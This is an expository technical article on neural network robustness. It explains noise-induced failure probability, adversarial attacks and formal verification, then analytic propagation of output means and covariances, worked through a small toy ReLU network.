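# Predictive uncertainty of neural networks under input noise and adversarial perturbation

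## Random and worst-case perturbations of a network's input

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Once training has set the weights, the network always returns the same output for the same input, but the input itself may change. A perturbation is any change added to an input. It can be random, like the noise that cameras and radar add to their measurements, or adversarial, meaning that somebody chose it to cause an error. Research on predictive uncertainty under input perturbation is the study of how both kinds affect the network's output.

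*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a collision-avoidance network as an example. The network's inputs describe the positions, orientations and velocities of two aircraft, and its output is one of five steering decisions for an unmanned aircraft, such as "hard left" or "soft left". Any instrument that measures a velocity will be slightly off. This error is noise, since nobody chooses its direction, so it makes sense to ask how often it turns a right decision into a wrong one.

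If someone deliberately alters an input, it hardly matters how rarely the same change would occur by chance. For example, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign, and the Mobileye system that Tesla then used took the car 50 mph over the limit. Altering the input of an already trained model is usually called evasion, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists it among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning.

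### Layers, logits and margins

Each layer of a standard network takes a vector $x$, applies an affine map $y = Wx + b$ with weight matrix $W$ and bias vector $b$, and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of $y$. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) = \max(y, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result goes into the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer returns one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into positive numbers that add up to one, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which people usually interpret as class probabilities.

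What decides right or wrong is the margin, the correct class's logit minus a rival's. With several rivals the closest one counts:

$$m(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} z_j(x).$$

A negative margin means the input is misclassified. Webb and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign, as do Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, so in their formulas a positive value means misclassification and a tie counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues take the correct class $c$ to be the true label, while Webb and colleagues, in their image example, take it to be the network's own prediction on the unperturbed input. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the unperturbed input correctly.

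A very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and the margin

$$m(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 1.$$

At the nominal (unperturbed) input $(1, 0)$, both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 1. One can treat this as a two-class problem in which the correct class's logit is the sum of the hidden units and the other class's logit is always 1. Softmax then gives the correct class a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + e) \approx 0.73$. *Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) analyses networks with this structure, an affine map followed by a ReLU and another affine map.

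The $\ell_2$ norm measures the size of a perturbation $\delta$ by its ordinary length, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures it by its largest absolute entry. These can differ a lot in high dimensions. For example, raising all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.8.

Perturbing the example by $(-0.4, -0.3)$, which has $\ell_2$ norm 0.5 and $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.4, changes the input to $(0.6, -0.3)$. The hidden units become 0.6 and 0.3, and the margin drops to $-0.1$, so the network misclassifies the example. Adding the opposite perturbation, $(0.4, 0.3)$, to the original example raises the margin to 2.1. The two perturbations have the same size under either norm, so size alone doesn't determine how a perturbation affects the margin.

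The effect of a perturbation's direction depends on the gradient, the vector of rates at which an output changes as each input changes. Around $(1, 0)$ both hidden units are active and the margin is $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so its gradient is $(2, 1)$. The change under $(-0.4, -0.3)$ is therefore $2(-0.4) + 1(-0.3) = -1.1$. A sensor has no access to the gradient, but an attacker who has it can use it to choose a harmful direction, as the standard attacks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) do.

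### Pushing a random input through a fixed network

When a network's weights are fixed and its input is random, each draw of the input produces one margin. Over many draws, the margins form a distribution with a mean, a width and some fraction below zero, and all of its randomness comes from the input. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) emphasize this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, because much of deep-learning theory averages over random weights instead. Their test networks have random, untrained weights, but the algorithm receives one particular set of weights and averages only over inputs.

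Describing a random input takes a few quantities. The mean $\mu$ is the average vector. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has entries $\Sigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[(X_i - \mu_i)(X_j - \mu_j)]$. On its diagonal stand the variances, whose square roots are the standard deviations, and off the diagonal it records how far two entries move together. The usual choice of input distribution is the Gaussian, which a mean and a covariance fix completely. For a single variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density and cumulative function are

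$$\phi(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} e^{-t^2/2}, \qquad \Phi(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} \phi(u)\,du,$$

so that $\Phi(t)$ is the probability of a value below $t$. For mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a value below $t$ is $\Phi((t - \mu)/\sigma)$.

In the running example, each of the two inputs has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The first hidden unit switches off when $x_1$ falls below zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(-2)$, about 2.3%. The second switches off when $x_1 + x_2$ falls below zero. This sum has mean 1 and variance $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, so the probability is $\Phi(-1.41)$, about 7.9%.

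After one layer, the distribution is no longer Gaussian. ReLU maps every negative value to zero, so a hidden unit has a point mass at zero and the remaining part of a Gaussian curve above it. The two units also share $x_1$, so they tend to rise and fall together, and any method that treats them as independent rests on a false assumption. Alfadly and colleagues observe that one can find the full density of the ReLU units, but that a general final affine map makes the output's density much harder to find, so they compute the output's mean and variance instead.

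Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, pose the general problem of characterising the distribution of $f(X)$, given a Gaussian input $X$ and a network $f$. They note that evaluating this distribution exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm runs in manageable time on every large network, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Practical methods therefore approximate the distribution, bound it or sample from it.

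### Three questions about the same network

A network has worst-case robustness at an input, for a stated set of perturbations, if no perturbation in the set changes its answer. The example network lacks it for the set of all perturbations with $\ell_\infty$ norm up to 0.4, since $(-0.4, -0.3)$ belongs to the set and flips the answer. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists two related questions: how large the set can grow before it contains an error, and which perturbation in the set does the most damage to the prediction. Worst-case robustness and both of these questions concern whether bad inputs exist, regardless of how many there are.

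How probable is a change? This needs an input distribution $p$ in place of a set, and the answer is the failure probability,

$$P_{X \sim p}\big(m(X) \le 0\big) = \int \mathbf{1}[m(x) \le 0]\; p(x)\, dx,$$

where the bracket equals 1 on misclassified inputs and 0 elsewhere. Webb and colleagues argue that this is what most applications want. They think it almost certainly infeasible to train a vehicle's object classifier to be perfectly robust, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. Under Gaussian noise the failure probability of such a classifier will never be exactly zero, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every region of inputs, however remote. It can still fall far below any risk that an engineer would lose sleep over. Zhao divides the ground along similar lines, with worst-case questions for security and malicious settings, and probabilities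 for reliability in benign ones.

A standard deviation, or a covariance matrix when there are several logits, measures how widely the output spreads, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) treats the input as random and carries its mean and covariance forward layer by layer.

A wide spread in the margin is often a sign of fragility, but the spread can change without changing the failure probability. Multiplying the example's margin by ten makes its standard deviation ten times larger but keeps the sign of every margin. Exactly the same inputs fail, so the worst-case answer and the failure probability stay the same. The spread is informative about errors only together with the distance from the mean margin to zero.

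### What "predictive uncertainty" refers to

The phrase has at least three meanings in this literature, and some of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The kind of predictive uncertainty that matters most below is the spread in a network's output caused by uncertainty in its input. This spread depends on both the network and the input distribution, so it can't be defined without specifying how noisy the input is. Wright and colleagues note that some researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that is inherent in the process and that more training data would not remove.

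Softmax confidence is the number the network assigns to its chosen class, 0.73 in the example. It is computed from a single input, without a noise model. Multiplying the margin by ten raises it to 0.99995 without making the network more reliable. This is an extreme case of poor calibration, where a network's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Wright and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks trained in the ordinary way are often poorly calibrated.

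The remaining sense concerns the weights. Training data never determine the weights entirely, so a Bayesian neural network gives each weight a distribution instead of a single value. Suppose that the weight on $x_1$ in the first hidden unit could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. Then the margin at exactly $(1, 0)$, with a perfect sensor and no attacker, could also be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. More data would narrow the range. Researchers call this uncertainty about the weights epistemic uncertainty. It differs from output spread, but much of the same mathematics applies to propagating both through a network, so experiments on Bayesian neural networks also provide evidence about how accurate the propagation formulas are.

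### Who works on what, and where they disagree

Researchers in security and formal verification mostly study the worst case, either searching for a damaging perturbation or trying to prove that none exists. Others, including Alfadly, Wright, Kuang and their co-authors, prefer analytic propagation, which uses formulas to compute the output's distribution or its mean and covariance. Wright and colleagues argue that accuracy under attack can be a coarse and sometimes misleading measure of robustness because it depends on which attacks the tester chooses. A third group, whose work Zhao surveys, derives proven limits on the failure probability. Webb and colleagues estimate that probability by Monte Carlo sampling, running many random inputs through the network, with a refinement for failures too rare for plain sampling to find.

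The four mostly do different jobs, and a car maker may need all of them. But the evidence or the arguments conflict on three points.

Papers differ on how accurate the analytic approximations are. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (Diamzon and Venturi, 2025) reports that a suitable linearisation of the activation function gives accurate statistics even for large perturbations, on a network that represents a mathematical operator. Kuang and Lin construct tiny networks on which the error of linearisation is arbitrarily large, and then do the same for their own, more careful method. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) finds that the error of the standard moment formulas is small when averaged over test inputs but can be large at individual inputs, which may explain part of the difference. A small average error may not be enough for applications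 such as driving, where the error at each input matters.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks that are robust to noise are more robust to attacks. Alfadly and colleagues cite experiments in which penalizing the output's mean and variance during training improved robustness a hundredfold, against both Gaussian noise and popular attacks. In the image experiments of *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024), training with a rather small input standard deviation improved robustness to random noise but had the opposite effect for attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that worst-case robustness lowers ordinary accuracy and requires more training examples, whereas in some classes of problems a network can be robust to all but a tiny fraction of perturbations with almost none of these drawbacks. It would therefore be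 very useful to know whether this weaker robustness also provides some worst-case robustness.

Predictive uncertainty may not rise under attack, which would limit its use for detecting tampering. Wright and colleagues mention a related use, detecting inputs unlike the training data. In the running example, moving the input from $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$ switches off both hidden units. The margin becomes $-1$, and softmax gives the wrong class the same 0.73 that the right class had before. With the usual noise added, the margin stays at exactly $-1$ in roughly nine draws out of ten, so the wrong answer is considerably steadier than the right one was. This perturbation is large, and a toy network can show only that such a failure is possible. Experiments are needed to find how often it happens in trained networks.

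## The worst-case view: attack and verification

Suppose that each input of the example network has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The margin at $(1, 0)$ then has mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the failure probability is about four in a million. That may be low enough for a noisy sensor, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the input. The margin falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient $(2, 1)$, so an attacker can find the failure point with a single calculation. Moving the input $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.447, in that direction brings the margin to zero at $(0.6, -0.2)$, and no failing input is nearer in the $\ell_2$ norm.

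Attackers can also use their own copy of a network to search for inputs that fool it. Failed attempts there have no consequences, and attackers can reuse any input that works. For example, the tape on the speed-limit sign stays in place for the next car.

In trained image classifiers, too, the perturbations that cause errors can be hard to find by chance. Olivier and Raj (2022) note in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* that, within a small $\ell_2$ ball around an image, they are far too rare to measure by random sampling. Strong attacks still find them. In late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, listed an ordinarily trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The network classified 94.78% of the unperturbed test images correctly, but 0.00% under attack, both when the attacker could change each colour value by up to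 8/255 of its range and when the perturbation could have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.5.

### Searching for a failure

An attack looks for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit $\varepsilon$, usually by solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $L$ is the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class, so it grows as the margin shrinks.

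No formula gives this maximum for a deep network, so the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), approaches it in steps. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, Olivier and Raj write one step as

$$\delta_k' = \delta_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k} L(f(x+\delta_k), y)\big), \qquad \delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}(\delta_k', \varepsilon).$$

The first half moves every entry of the perturbation by a step size $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The second half, the projection, moves any entry beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ back to the nearer limit. For an $\ell_2$ limit, the projection instead multiplies the whole perturbation by $\min(1, \varepsilon/\|\delta_k'\|_2)$, which shortens it to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.

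In the example network with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.2$, PGD starts from no perturbation. Raising either input raises the margin, so PGD lowers both. The first step gives $(-0.2, -0.2)$ and a margin of 0.4, and the second gives $(-0.4, -0.4)$ and a margin of $-0.2$, which is a failure. A third step would overshoot to $(-0.6, -0.6)$, and clipping would return it to $(-0.4, -0.4)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 instead, the attack ends at $(-0.3, -0.3)$ with a margin of 0.1, so it does not cause a failure.

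A successful attack is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on the perturbed input. It also gives an upper bound on the safe distance, which is the distance from the nominal input to the nearest failure. For example, the perturbation $(-0.4, -0.3)$ from the previous section has length 0.5, so the $\ell_2$ safe distance is at most 0.5. Its true value is 0.447. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) base their evaluations on minimum-norm attacks, which search directly for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The distance these attacks return can still be larger than the safe distance, but never smaller.

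A failed attack does not prove that no failure exists. On a deep network the loss can have many local maxima, and PGD may get stuck at one of them while a failure exists somewhere else. Testers therefore restart it from many random points, but it can still miss failures. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between programs for verifying neural networks, has a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose makers deliberately hid failures that PGD has trouble finding. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the benchmark's 60 problems, SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry that uses PGD for its search, found no failures, while the competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

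### Proving that there is no failure

Verification tries to prove that no point in the perturbation set fails. The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each number in the network by a range that is certain to contain it. Here is the calculation for the example network at $(1, 0)$ with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3:

1. The inputs are $x_1 \in [0.7, 1.3]$ and $x_2 \in [-0.3, 0.3]$.
2. The first hidden unit receives $x_1 \in [0.7, 1.3]$. The second receives $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and at most $1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6$.
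3. ReLU turns a range $[l, u]$ into $[\max(l,0), \max(u,0)]$. Both ranges are positive, so they stay the same.
4. The sum of the hidden units is in $[1.1, 2.9]$, and subtracting 1 gives a margin in $[0.1, 1.9]$.

The margin is therefore at least 0.1 on the whole square, which contains infinitely many inputs, and this is a certificate. In a general affine layer, the lower bound on an output uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight:

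$$\underline{y}_i = b_i + \sum_j \big( \max(W_{ij}, 0)\, l_j + \min(W_{ij}, 0)\, u_j \big).$$

For the upper bound, $l_j$ and $u_j$ swap places.

The certificate shows that the $\ell_\infty$ safe distance is more than 0.3, and the attack showed that it is at most 0.4. The exact distance is $1/3$, since lowering both inputs by $r$ reduces the margin to $1 - 3r$.

Interval bounds happened to be exact in this case, but often they are too pessimistic. Suppose the same two hidden units feed a different output, with margin

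$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.7.$$

With the same limit of 0.3, both units stay active, $x_1$ cancels, and the margin is $x_2 + 0.7$, which is at least 0.4. Interval bounds don't account for this cancellation. They combine the lowest value of the first term, 0.4, with the highest value of the second, 1.3, although no single input produces both, and give a lower bound of $-0.2$. The method therefore can't certify the input, even though it is safe. A verifier that can return "unknown" for a safe input is called incomplete, and that result is not evidence of a failure.

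Better methods track how each unit depends on the inputs. Linear bound propagation, the basis of α,β-CROWN, bounds each hidden unit by linear functions instead of constants. In the altered network this is easy until the limit is large enough for a unit to switch off. At a limit of 0.6, for example, the second unit receives anything from $-0.2$ to 2.2. The method then replaces ReLU with a straight line below it, and the choice of line matters. The line $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \ge 0$ gives a margin of at least $-0.9$, which is too low to prove the input safe, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \ge y$ gives at least 0.1, which is enough. α,β-CROWN uses gradients to choose the slopes of these lines throughout the network.

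When no choice of line is good enough, a verifier can split the problem into two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off, so that ReLU is exactly linear in each. This is called branch and bound, and with enough splits it settles every case for a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic. However, the number of branches can double with every unit whose state is uncertain. A method that always settles every case quickly is unlikely to be found, because it would also solve 3-SAT quickly, a logic problem for which no efficient general method is known. One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks demonstrates this connection by translating 3-SAT formulas into small ReLU networks, so that a failing input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

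### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

PGD depends on a useful gradient. Some defences spoil the gradient without removing the failures, which is known as gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

Multiplying both logits of the example network by 1000 is enough to mask the gradient. At $(1, 0)$, softmax now gives the correct class a probability so close to one that a computer rounds it to exactly one. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so PGD doesn't move. A tester who runs the usual attack would report that the network withstands perturbations of any size, but it still fails on the same inputs as before, including $(0.6, -0.4)$. In this case, the attack works again if it follows the gradient of the margin instead of the loss. Other defences mask gradients in different ways, for example by rounding the input, and need different remedies.

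An evaluation therefore has to be adapted to the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that testers assume the attacker knows how the defence works, attack the complete system, and change the loss function where necessary. It also recommends checking that accuracy drops to the level of random guessing when the allowed perturbation is very large. The network with the multiplied logits would fail this check under ordinary PGD, which would show that the attack is broken. The evaluation also has to be adapted for a detector that flags inputs with high predictive uncertainty, because an attacker who knows about the detector can try to keep the uncertainty low.

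Defences that performed well in their own papers have often done badly in later tests. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. In late 2020, its list included four defences that classified more than 89% of unperturbed images correctly but less than 2% under attack. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether gradient masking or something else had made these defences look strong. RobustBench describes adaptive attacks as valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise, so it restricts which kinds of models can enter. Someone still has to design an attack to test a defence that falls outside those restrictions.

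### Leaderboard and competition results

*RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. Attacks can give only an upper bound on this share, often called adversarial accuracy, because an input on which they fail may still be misclassified under a perturbation they did not find. With several attacks, an input should count as robust only if all of them fail on it. If one attack breaks the first half of the test images and another breaks the second half, averaging the two results gives 50%, but robust accuracy is 0%.

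Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks. The best model in each category had these accuracies:

| Images and perturbation limit | Unperturbed | Under attack | Best ordinary network, unperturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
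| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best result in the first row has risen from 65.87% in late 2020, but a quarter of the images are still misclassified under changes of up to 8 steps in 255. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so more recent defences may be better. Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the category, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

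Accuracy figures measured under attack are upper bounds, and better attacks can still lower them. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own combinations of minimum-norm attacks on 13 held-out defences. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, a combination limited to 4,000 passes through the network did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. When they varied the perturbation limit, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking. They recommend reporting accuracy as a curve over all perturbation sizes, because two networks' curves can cross.

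Verification does not depend on the attack in this way, but it takes much more computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an older image classifier. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a failing input. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, finished close behind.

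Network size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allowed changes to every pixel. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200, for pixel changes of 1/255. The benchmark's makers had deliberately made those 200 problems hard by removing the images that simple bounds could settle. They had also removed nearly all images on which attacks succeed. The 200 out of 200 reported for another tool, ACT, on the same benchmark therefore calls for caution, because a verifier that wrongly declared everything safe would have got the same score.

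The incomplete methods fell well short of the complete ones on CIFAR-100. SuperSimple, which tries linear bounds but never splits, verified none of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN verified 127. The benchmark again excluded images that basic linear bounds could certify, which explains at least part of SuperSimple's score of zero.

The best evidence of what verification achieves on a whole test set comes from networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, which were trained to be easy to certify. One of them classifies 83.54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255 and 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a limit of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35.49%, less than half of the 75.28% that the leaderboard's best network keeps under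 attack. These two figures come from different networks, so they aren't bounds on the same quantity, but they show how much robust accuracy one currently gives up to get a proof. Randomized smoothing can certify larger networks, but its certificate applies to a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the network's own answer.

A proof produced by software is only as reliable as the software. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid failing input, while α,β-CROWN had one. Rounding is another source of error, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers run the network with finite precision. When the margin is very close to zero, the order in which a program adds numbers can change the predicted class.

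### The complaint about adversarial accuracy

Wright and colleagues criticise adversarial accuracy and cite Olivier and Raj, whose objection goes beyond the choice of attack. Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every image. A strong attack would still find one of the remaining 1%, so adversarial accuracy would be zero, the same as with no defence.

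In the example network, the perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of exactly 0.5 form a circle, and only those within about 27 degrees of the worst direction, about 15% of the circle, cause a failure. The input still counts as a complete failure at this limit, so the worst-case result does not show that the other 85% are harmless.

As a remedy, Olivier and Raj propose adversarial sparsity. For an $\ell_2$ limit, they pick a random direction, restrict PGD to a certain angle around it, and find the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds. Sparsity is the average of this angle over many directions, usually 100, and a large value means that failures are hard to find. In the example it is about 65 degrees, and it would be 90 if only a single direction failed. On CIFAR-10 networks, sparsity revealed differences that adversarial accuracy misses. For instance, training with altered copies of the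 images made failures sparser even without adversarial training, but not enough to change the accuracy under attack.

Defenders of the worst-case view can answer that an attacker needs only the remaining 1% of failures. Removing the other 99% helps if attackers search badly or have little time, but many defences have relied on that assumption and failed. Olivier and Raj themselves explain that researchers stopped grading defences by a mixture of weak and strong attacks because masked gradients make the weak ones fail without making the network safer. Their results also partly support the strict standard, since most of the defences that strong attacks had broken did not reduce the number of failures at all, so a score of zero was fair. Measuring sparsity also depends on the attack, because it uses PGD to decide whether a region contains a failure.

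A stronger objection is that robust accuracy scores depend on the choice of attack. Standard attacks make scores comparable and adaptive attacks make them more trustworthy, but only a proof removes that dependence. The published scores for the networks at the top of the leaderboard come from attacks, so their true robust accuracy could be lower by an unknown amount.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions about how common failures are. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial robustness isn't necessarily a valid measure of robustness to changes that happen by chance. For example, in the noise calculation at the start of this section, the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.447 regardless of the noise level, but the network fails in about four draws in a million when the standard deviation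 is 0.1 and in roughly one draw out of five when it is 0.5.

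## The distributional view: computing the output's mean and covariance

The example network's failure rate of four in a million followed from its margin's mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.22. Analytic propagation uses formulas to compute the mean and standard deviation of a whole network's output, and the covariances when there are several outputs. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, prefer formulas to sampling wherever both are available, because a formula is often more accurate and other people can reproduce its result without a record of the random draws.

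The two main ways to compute the output's mean and covariance are linearisation and moment matching. Linearisation replaces the network with a simpler function whose output distribution is easy to work out. Moment matching keeps the network unchanged and replaces the distributions inside it with simpler ones.

### Linearisation

For small changes of the input, a network behaves almost like a linear function:

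$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + J(x - \mu).$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, has one row per output, and each row is that output's gradient at the nominal input $\mu$. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is again Gaussian, so the approximate output distribution has

$$\text{mean } f(\mu), \qquad \text{covariance } J \Sigma J^\top.$$

Statisticians call this the delta method. For a single output $m$ and independent noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input, the covariance reduces to one number,

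$$\mathrm{Var}(m) \approx \sigma^2 \, \|\nabla m(\mu)\|_2^2.$$

The example network has gradient $(2, 1)$ at the input $(1, 0)$, and the gradient's squared length is 5. Noise of 0.1 therefore gives a variance of 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.22. With the usual noise of 0.5, the variance is 1.25 and the mean stays at 1. The matrix version also handles correlated noise. If the errors in the two inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would rise to 1.75, because errors that push the margin the same way would tend to occur together. A correlation of $-0.5$ would lower it to 0.75.

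Linearisation uses only the slope at the nominal input, so it treats both hidden units as always on. At a noise level of 0.5, the first unit switches off in 2.3% of draws and the second in 7.9%. A unit that is off outputs zero, but its linear approximation goes negative. This makes the linearised mean slightly too low and the variance too high.

Linearisation can also underestimate the variance. At the input $(-1, 0)$, the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.14 because noise sometimes switches a unit on. Linearisation gives a variance of zero, since both units are off at the input itself and the gradient there is zero.

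For smooth activation functions, linearisation's leading error in the mean comes from curvature and equals half the trace of $H\Sigma$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Kuang and Lin show that omitting this term is what limits linearisation at small noise levels. Adding it would not help a ReLU network, because the network's second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks and so do not show how close the nearest kink is.

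The unscented transformation, which comes from navigation and tracking, doesn't use derivatives. It runs $2n+1$ chosen inputs through a network with $n$ inputs and computes a weighted mean and covariance of the outputs. With the settings that Kuang and Lin use for its older version, four points have nonzero weight in the example, each about 0.71 from the nominal input along one of the axes. Both units are on at all four points, so the transformation again gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25.

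### Moment matching, layer by layer

Moment matching alternates between two steps. The first takes the mean and covariance through the affine part of a layer, $y = Wx + b$:

$$\mu_y = W\mu_x + b, \qquad \Sigma_y = W \Sigma_x W^\top.$$

This step is exact for any distribution. In the example, the hidden units receive $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. Both have mean 1, their variances are 0.25 and 0.5, and their covariance is 0.25 because they share $x_1$. Their correlation is $0.25/\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71$.

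The second step computes the mean and covariance after the activation function, on the assumption that $y$ is Gaussian. For a single ReLU, one integrates over the values at which the unit is on. Writing $y = \mu + \sigma t$, where $t$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \int_{-\mu/\sigma}^{\infty} (\mu + \sigma t)\, \phi(t)\, dt = \mu\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\, \phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

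The last term follows from $t\phi(t) = -\phi'(t)$. The same method gives the variance. With $a = \mu/\sigma$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \sigma^2 \big[(1 + a^2)\,\Phi(a) + a\,\phi(a)\big] - \mathbb{E}[z]^2.$$

For the first hidden unit, $\mu/\sigma = 2$, so the mean is $0.977 + 0.5 \times 0.054 = 1.004$ and the variance is 0.240. For the second unit, $\mu/\sigma = 1.41$, the mean is 1.025 and the variance is 0.435. Both means are above 1 because ReLU sets negative values to zero, and both variances are below the pre-activation variances of 0.25 and 0.5.

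Wright and colleagues trace these two formulas, as applied to neural networks, to Frey and Hinton (1999). They add the mean for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input $y$ by $\Phi(y)$. Means for several common activation functions are:

| Activation | Definition | Mean when $y$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviside step | 1 if $y > 0$, otherwise 0 | $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ |
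| ReLU | $\max(y, 0)$ | $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)$ |
| GELU | $y\,\Phi(y)$ | $\mu\,\Phi\big(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\,\phi\big(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\big)$ |
| Sine | $\sin y$ | $e^{-\sigma^2/2} \sin\mu$ |
| Logistic sigmoid | $s(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ | approximately $s\big(\mu/\sqrt{1 + 0.368\,\sigma^2}\big)$ |

For example, a GELU unit returns 0.841 for an input of exactly 1. If the input has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the unit's mean output is 0.874. The sigmoid's mean output has no known exact formula. The constant 0.368 in its approximation is an empirical fit, and Wright and colleagues find that the best value depends on the range of means and variances.

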